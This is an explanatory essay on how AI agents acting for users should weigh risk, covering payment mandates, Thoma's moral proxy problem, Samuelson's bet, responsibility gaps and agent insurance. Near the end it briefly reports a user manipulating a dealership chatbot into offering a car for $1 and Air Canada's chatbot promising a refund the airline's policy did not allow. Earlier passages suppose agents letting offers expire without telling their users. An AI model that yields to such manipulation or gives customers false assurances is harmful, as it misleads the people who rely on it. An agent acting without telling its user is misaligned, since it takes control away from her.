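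A payment mandate is a standing authorisation to pay, with conditions such as a maximum price, a list of sellers and an expiry date. These conditions limit what the agent can spend but usually leave it a choice of risks. Suppose a user authorises up to $500 for a flight to a wedding. The trip is worth $1,000 to her, but there is a 20% chance that she won't be able to go. The mandate allows either a non-refundable ticket for $300 or a refundable one for $400. The cheaper ticket is better by $20 on average, but under Buchak's formula anyone with a k above about 1.29 would prefer the refundable one. The user could settle the choice by adding a condition about risk, such as "refundable tickets only, unless the saving is more than $150".

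*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, recommends setting limits by task, with stricter limits for actions that nobody can undo, such as making a trade or sending an email, than for drafting the email. It also recommends that agents sometimes stop and ask a person to check a request that is technically allowed but ambiguous. Letting an offer expire can be as irreversible as making a purchase, so the approval steps in Dots and Muse should also apply when an agent is about to let an offer on a good flat expire.

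In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) found little sign that users keep dangerous tasks for themselves, as a developer might hope they would. They gave 73 undergraduates 16 tasks on a website for managing posts and user accounts, and 50 of the students could use an AI assistant. The students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per task when deleting something and 0.25 when updating something, but the differences between types of task weren't statistically significant. About half of the variation in use of the assistant was between people, and instructing some of them to rely on it as much as possible raised their use only slightly.

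The students were deleting records on a site built for the experiment, so they probably had less to fear than someone whose agent can empty a bank account. They may also have worded the riskier requests more carefully, which a count of messages wouldn't show. Still, because some users will delegate almost any task, the result supports Dizon and colleagues' advice to build confirmations, previews and reversible operations into how the agent works.

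Too many confirmations make each one less useful. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one person can oversee before fatigue leads to mistakes, and a single agent that asks fifty times a day could cause the same problem. Requests can also come too late. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars alerted its human supervisor 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the crash as a warning to developers who might ask for last-second approval to protect themselves from blame. Real approval requires time and the relevant facts. A user who is asked "Buy this ticket for $300?" knows the price, but to approve the risk she also needs to know that the ticket is non-refundable and what the alternative costs.

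### When the user's attitude changes

Even a good estimate goes out of date. Suppose an agent's estimate of η is typically off by 0.2 when new, and the user's true η drifts at random by about 0.1 a year. After five years the typical error is √(0.2² + 5 × 0.1²) = 0.3, the same as the error from using only the population average in the earlier pooling example. The agent would then have good reason to ask questions that weren't worth asking when the estimate was new.

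A large loss is harder to handle than a gradual change in attitude. If a user sells all her shares after losing $30,000, she may have become more cautious, expect another fall, need the remaining money for rent, or be upset this week. If an agent treated the sale as a permanent change of attitude, it could keep her out of shares for years. It would do better to carry out the sale if she insists, ask her why, and ask again a few months later before changing its long-term estimate.

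If the agent applies what it learns in one area of life only to that area, as Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend, the sale of the shares won't lead it to book longer layovers. But some events should affect its decisions in every area. If she loses her job, she can afford less risk with her savings, her car and her holidays, even if her attitude hasn't changed. A developer could let the agent use facts about a user's circumstances in every area while keeping a separate estimate of her attitude for each.

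The agent's choice may also change the attitude it is trying to follow. Pettigrew's *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes* (2023) describes an unconscious patient with one of two ailments.

| | Ailment 1 (25%) | Ailment 2 (75%) | Value if risk-neutral | Value at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 10 | 7 | 7.75 | 7.19 |
| Treatment 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 6.5 |

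The patient is cautious, with a k of 2, so it seems the doctor should choose Treatment 1. But if the patient has Ailment 2, the disappointing result will make her risk-neutral, and she will wish the doctor had chosen Treatment 2. In every other case she stays cautious.

The doctor can't simply average the patient's present and future attitudes to risk, because her future attitude depends on which ailment she has. Pettigrew also considers minimising her justified complaints. A complaint is measured by how much better off she would have been with the treatment she prefers afterwards. Treatment 1 has a 75% chance of leading to a complaint of 3, and Treatment 2 has a 25% chance of leading to a complaint of 8. A cautious person would rather risk the smaller complaint and choose Treatment 1. A risk-neutral person would compare the averages, 2.25 and 2, and choose Treatment 2. The choice therefore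 still depends on attitude to risk, which is the disagreement the method was meant to settle.

For everyday decisions, the agent can reasonably use its user's current attitude to risk, because she made her plans with that attitude and the agent can adjust if it changes. A change in attitude matters more for choices she can't reverse, such as converting a pension into a fixed income for life. Before she makes such a choice, the agent should tell her that people sometimes feel differently about a risk once they have seen the result.

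The agent can also check with her afterwards. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a particularly bad result, it should tell her that the result had a 20% chance of happening and ask whether to continue choosing this way. This is better than asking her to rate the result, because it directs her attention to the gamble. But if the agent asks only after failures, it will hear from her only when she is most likely to want less risk. It should also ask after some successes, and tell her about gambles it turned down that would have paid off.

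The stated odds may also be wrong. One failure is hardly evidence against an estimated 20% chance of failure, but a record of many choices can be. If ten independent choices each had a 20% chance of failing, five or more would fail only about 3% of the time. An agent that sees five or more failures in ten such choices should check how it estimates the odds before asking its user to become more cautious.

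## Many choices and many users: whom the agent acts for and who is answerable

A choice that looks too risky to make once can look attractive when repeated a hundred times. A user usually sees one choice, while the company behind her agent decides how thousands of agents will handle all choices of that kind. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the resulting difficulty the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent that can't be responsible for its own acts must be acting for some human, but it is often unclear which one. It might act for its user, for whoever would have made the decision without it, or for the designers and regulators who control many such agents at once.

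### One rescue or a hundred

Thoma imagines a rescue centre run by software that can send a team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1 the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2 it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Going to Accident 2 saves more people on average (1.5), so risk-neutral software would always send the team there. Thoma expects many human coordinators to choose Accident 1, even with time to think, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

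A human coordinator may face such a choice once in a career, but the software's designer decides every case in advance. Over 100 independent cases, always choosing Accident 1 saves 100 people. Always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average, with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of saving fewer than 100, so playing safe every time looks unreasonable. Thoma concludes that an agent acting for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral in each case, while one acting for an individual should sometimes be cautious.

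The strength of the argument depends on the odds. Thoma also mentions a version in which the chance of saving three people is only 34%. Accident 2 still has the better average, 1.02 lives, but over 100 cases the risky policy saves fewer people than the safe one about 46% of the time. That figure falls below 1% only after about 27,000 cases. A designer who relies on the long run therefore needs to know roughly how many cases the software will handle.

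Designers usually write down an agent's goals and how to trade them off, then train the agent to achieve the highest average score. Thoma points out that this makes the agent risk-neutral about its goals, which is easy to justify from the designer's position and much harder to justify from a cautious user's. Most designers have therefore already chosen their own position over the user's, perhaps without noticing.

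### One user and a hundred bets

A single user also makes many choices. The coin bet that wins $200 or loses $100 is worth −$25 to a cautious user whose k is 2, so a faithful proxy refuses it. If the offer comes 100 times and the proxy considers each bet separately, it refuses them all and she gains nothing.

Together, 100 independent bets gain $5,000 on average. The chance that they lose money overall is 1 in 2,300, the same as in the rescue example, because there too the possible gain is twice the possible loss (choosing Accident 2 over Accident 1 either gains two lives or loses one). Her own attitude to risk also favours taking all 100 bets, because the worse of two such runs still averages about $4,155. Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), which uses this example, gives a slightly lower figure, $4,004.56.

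The last column of the table assumes that each dollar matters equally to her.

| Bets taken together | Average result | Chance of losing money | Value at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 50% | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | 25% | −$12.50 |
| 3 | $150 | 12.5% | $9.38 |
| 12 | $600 | 7.3% | $310 |
| 100 | $5,000 | 0.04% | $4,155 |

She should accept any package of three or more. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* turns this into an objection to Buchak's theory. People face small risks all their lives, and anyone who took the future ones into account would be nearly risk-neutral about each, so the theory would recommend much the same choices as ordinary expected utility. The more practical difficulty for someone designing a proxy is that a k estimated from single choices doesn't determine how many choices the agent should group together. Two agents with the same k could behave very differently if one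 evaluated each trade separately and the other evaluated a year of trades together.

Clatterbuck and colleagues expect automation to push cautious people towards risk neutrality because agents can repeat choices that people now make rarely. Their example is a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. They give its average gain as $250, but it is $125. A series of 100 flips loses money about 7% of the time.

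The package is only worth having if she sticks to it. After 99 bets, the last one is a single bet, worth −$25 to her, and she will refuse it if she decides afresh. If she foresees that, she will treat the 99th as a single bet too, and so on back to the first. The argument therefore assumes what decision theorists call resolute choice: carrying out a plan even when the next step looks unattractive by itself. Software can do this more easily than a person can, but its user would have to agree to the plan and not cancel it after four losses in a row.

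### Samuelson's colleague

The coin bet comes from *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), in which the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering it to several colleagues at lunch. One refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would gladly take 100 such bets.

Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility can't consistently refuse one bet and accept a series of 100, provided he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could bring him to. However the first 99 bets turned out, he would refuse the last one. With that bet gone, the same reasoning applies to the 99th, and so on until none are left. Being almost certain to come out ahead doesn't justify the colleague's choice, because the unlikely losses could be very large. If you always chose whatever would probably leave you better off, you would also accept a 51% chance of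 winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million.

The economist Matthew Rabin later showed that other utility functions besides the exponential also lead from refusing small bets to absurd refusals of large ones. If the colleague refuses the coin bet at every level of wealth, each dollar of his next $200 must be worth, on average, at most half as much to him as each dollar of the $100 he might lose. The same reasoning applies to every further $200, so the average value of a dollar at least halves each time. When these values are added up, no gain, however large, is worth more to him than the last $200 he owns. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* reports that he should therefore refuse an even chance of losing $200 or winning $20,000.

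Hardly anyone would refuse that bet. The user with a k of 2 wouldn't, because it is worth $4,850 to her. An agent that explained her small refusals by a curved utility function could turn down excellent offers on her behalf. Samuelson warns against applying his theorem too broadly. If the colleague would accept a single bet once he was somewhat richer, a long series might be worth taking.

### Where pooling fails

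All these figures are for independent bets. If one coin flip decided all 100 bets, the user would win $20,000 or lose $10,000. The average would still be $5,000, but she would lose half the time, and the package would be worth −$2,500 to her. An agent that buys 100 technology shares, or makes 100 purchases based on one mistaken belief about prices, is closer to this case than to 100 separate coin flips. The problem is larger for a designer, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to the flash crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading.

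A long series of bets also doesn't help someone who can't afford to finish it. Suppose the user has $300, takes the bets one after another and has to stop if the money runs out. She has about a 24% chance of going broke, and more than half of that comes from losing the first three bets. With $1,000, her chance of going broke falls to about 0.8%.

Pooling fails in a different way when the bets belong to different people. Suppose 100 users with a k of 2 are each offered the bet once, and the company has set all their agents to accept. Together the users gain $5,000 on average, but about half of them lose $100 and nobody receives the total. Each agent has accepted a bet that was worth −$25 to its user. As in Mogensen's example, the combined total doesn't show what each person wants.

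The users could solve this by agreeing beforehand to share the results equally. Each user would then hold a hundredth of every bet, and her combined share would still average $50 and be worth about $41.55 to her. Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for something similar, 100 bets of $2 against $1. He argued that insurers make each shipowner safer mainly by dividing the risk among more owners, and much less by adding ships. Few apps share gains and losses among their users, so a company can't use the average across all users to justify a gamble for one of them.

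A rescue service has a stronger justification for the risky policy, because nobody knows in advance which accident a given person will be in. If she is equally likely to be any of the victims, the policy raises her chance of survival by half.

### What each answer costs

Thoma argues that both answers to the moral proxy problem involve sacrifices. Letting agents act for their users respects reasonable disagreement about risk, and it suggests giving users a risk setting they can change. Users are also closer to any harm. They decide to use the agent, they may be there when it goes wrong, and they have to live with the memory. But if agents copy their users' caution, the combined results will almost certainly be worse than those of a risk-neutral design, and designers would have to ignore consequences they can plainly foresee.

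If agents act for designers instead, the totals improve. This answer also fits designers' position, since they make thousands of choices at once. But agents will sometimes do things their users would reject even after careful thought, and companies or governments would control decisions that millions of people used to make separately. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, whereas the systems making these decisions may face little democratic oversight.

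The two answers sometimes agree. Self-driving cars that coordinate their driving could prevent traffic jams, so each owner has her own reason to accept a common setting. A cautious coordinator at the rescue centre has no such reason, because her odds don't change when other coordinators become bolder.

In an essay for the London School of Economics, Thoma says the right answer may vary with the context. For personal agents, a reasonable test is whether one user gets the average result of many bets. If she will face many similar, independent bets whose losses she could bear, her agent should show her the likely total and propose a policy. If the bets are spread over many users, the total gives none of them a reason to gamble. The designer's view is stronger when an agent endangers outsiders, as a car does, because they did not choose its risk setting.

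### Shared agency and its limits

When an agent's gamble fails, people will ask who is responsible. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when somebody seems to have brought about a harm but nobody seems answerable for it. Clatterbuck and colleagues trace one argument for such gaps to Robert Sparrow. According to this argument, neither the developers nor the user controls an autonomous system, and it makes no sense to hold the system itself morally responsible.

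They prefer a reply by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that a machine usually acts together with the people supervising it. He compares this to a bank robbery in which a child holds the gun while the adult who planned it keeps watch, ready to give orders. The adult is accountable even though the child does most of the work.

On this view, responsibility depends largely on who supervises. Nyholm contrasts two crashes from 2016. In one, a Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck, and he supposes that the person inside had been told to supervise and take over if necessary. In the other, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus while Google, not the passenger, was monitoring the car's performance. It could make sense to hold the Tesla's occupant accountable, but Google was at least partly responsible for the second crash, as it acknowledged. A user who approves each purchase her agent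 makes resembles the Tesla's occupant, but she is more like Google's passenger when the agent lets a good offer expire without telling her.

Formal supervision can also be a way to shift blame. After the fatal Uber crash of 2018, prosecutors charged only the test driver, who pleaded guilty to a lesser crime than negligent homicide. Federal investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but they also found that an automatic braking system, which Uber had switched off, would probably have prevented the crash. The driver said she thought the system was on. A whistleblower called the company "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility".

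Thoma doubts that designers and users can easily share responsibility when their positions justify different settings. If self-driving cars copy their owners' caution and almost certainly cause more deaths overall, it seems unfair to blame the designers, who could justify the setting only from the owners' point of view. If the cars are instead risk-neutral and often save nobody when they could have saved someone for certain, it seems just as unfair to blame the owners, who wouldn't have made that choice.

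The objection is weaker if the designer answers for testing the agent and explaining its settings, and the user answers for the setting she picked. This division doesn't work if she never knew there was a setting.

### Acts the user would not have done

Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, reaches a more worrying conclusion for users. The avatars would learn from a person's conversations and decisions, then attend meetings or do work online in her place. Sweeney argues that once other people accept such an avatar as both representing and replacing her, its acts count as hers, so she is responsible for them and there is no responsibility gap. But the avatar will often have to act without knowing what she would do, so she may have to answer for something she would never have done.

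Suppose she tells her avatar how to vote at a meeting and, just before the vote, her candidate turns out to be a fraud. Her instructions don't cover that. An avatar that did nothing whenever it was unsure would be close to useless, and people can be liable for failing to act. Sweeney worries that employers might encourage staff to use avatars so that there is always an employee to blame.

An uncertain estimate of a user's attitude to risk creates the same gap. If her agent answers a job offer by demanding more money and the employer withdraws the offer, she loses the job, even if she would have accepted at once. If the developer made the agent risk-neutral because that works best across all users, her loss also results from an attitude chosen from somebody else's point of view.

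The argument depends heavily on Sweeney's definition of a full proxy, which requires that people attribute the proxy's acts to the person it represents. This attribution depends on social convention, which can limit the acts it covers. In one of Sweeney's examples, Bill sends John to vote for him at a council meeting, and John picks a fight there. Bill is responsible for the vote but not for the fight. People might likewise decide that an agent's ordinary purchases bind its user but its wild gambles don't.

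### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a bereavement refund that the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but a Canadian tribunal held it to the promise. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that the tribunal member found Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and was "responsible for all the information on its website".

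A user manipulated a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into offering a new car for $1, but the dealership fared better than Air Canada and didn't have to honour the offer. The user had exploited a flaw, whereas Air Canada's customer had asked an ordinary question and believed the answer.

The airline's case is only a partial guide to personal agents. Suppose a user's agent promises a landlord that she will rent a flat for a year. She put the agent to work, as Air Canada did with its chatbot, and the landlord may have turned other tenants away. But the airline could check its chatbot's answers against its own policy, and she has no comparable way to test a product she subscribes to for $20 a month. Reasonable care may mean little more than setting sensible limits and reading her notifications. The case is also limited because it concerned false information. An agent that turns down a good offer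 hasn't misinformed anyone, so the ruling offers little guidance on badly judged risks.

In September 2024, Clatterbuck and colleagues called the law on AI agents murky and predicted a patchwork of rulings until a new approach to liability emerged. They expected courts to ask whether an act expressed the intentions of the user or the developer, and whether either could have foreseen or controlled it. If agents came to match their users very accurately, courts might treat the agents as genuine proxies and hold developers less responsible. Developers would then have a reason to defer to users that is unrelated to the users' interests, and they could be tempted to exaggerate how good the match is.

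Developers would still owe their customers reasonable care. Clatterbuck and colleagues take this principle from *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the founding case of modern negligence law, which requires people to avoid foreseeable injury to anyone closely affected by their actions. If a user's caution is an end in itself, reasonable care includes calibrating the agent carefully to her attitude to risk, since even a gamble that wins can harm her. If her caution is only a means, the developer mainly owes her thorough testing.

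Developers can also say in advance what they will answer for. Google, for example, promised users of its Duet AI tool that it would assume the legal risk if anyone challenged them over copyright.

### Insuring an agent's work

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose deciding in advance who pays if something goes wrong. Their Agentic Risk Standard is a set of rules for holding and releasing money when an AI agent does a job. The fee goes into escrow, where a third party holds it until the work passes a check. Escrow is enough for a job such as making a slide deck, because the customer can lose only the fee. For a job such as trading, the customer must also hand over money up front, so the standard adds an underwriter, who estimates the risk, charges a premium, may demand collateral from the agent, and repays covered losses.

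In the running example, a user, Andy, asks his assistant to have $10 changed into Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium 20 cents and the collateral $1. Releasing the $10 requires the assistant's signature plus one from either Andy or the underwriter. If Andy has paid for cover, the money can move without his signing again. Without cover, he has to accept the full risk himself or the job ends. The assistant can therefore never accept an uninsured risk for him, which is a useful rule for any agent that is unsure how cautious its user is.

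Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. The table shows the results when the underwriter estimated each job's risk perfectly. The margin is what the underwriter added to the expected payout to set the premium.

| Margin | Jobs with cover requested | Fall in users' losses | Underwriter's final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 61% | −1,412 |
| 100% | 13% | 24% | Positive |

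They conclude that an underwriter needs a margin to survive, and a 10% margin was enough to leave it with 3,419. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because with no margin their formula makes the underwriter break even on average, so its loss in this run was bad luck. Still, an insurer with no reserves can't survive bad luck. The fall in users' losses also leaves out the premiums users paid.

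Insurance is worth more to cautious users. Suppose a job puts $1,000 at risk, with a 15% chance of losing it all. The average loss is $150, but a user with a k of 2 would pay up to $277.50 to remove the risk. Once she is fully insured, her agent no longer needs a measure of her caution for that job, because she no longer risks losing the money.

However, the underwriter pays only for failures that the agreement defines, such as an unauthorised transfer. An agent that takes a gamble its user would have refused may be working as designed. If it turns down $9,000 for her car and later sells it for $8,000, the underwriter would have to establish what she would have done. A written instruction to take any offer above $8,500 would settle the claim, but an estimate of her k would be open to dispute. *RAILS* (2026) proposes a separate clearing layer that would determine whether systems like this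 one release a fee, refund a payment, seize collateral or pay a claim, but that layer would still need a definition of failure.

Underwriters also depend on pooling. Each job in the simulation succeeded or failed independently, but if thousands of agents run on one model, a single flaw could make many of them fail in the same week. Pooling would then give the underwriter little protection. It would be even worse off if it had also underestimated the risk. In the simulation, an underwriter that missed every real risk attracted 82% of the jobs and lost 67,483 overall.
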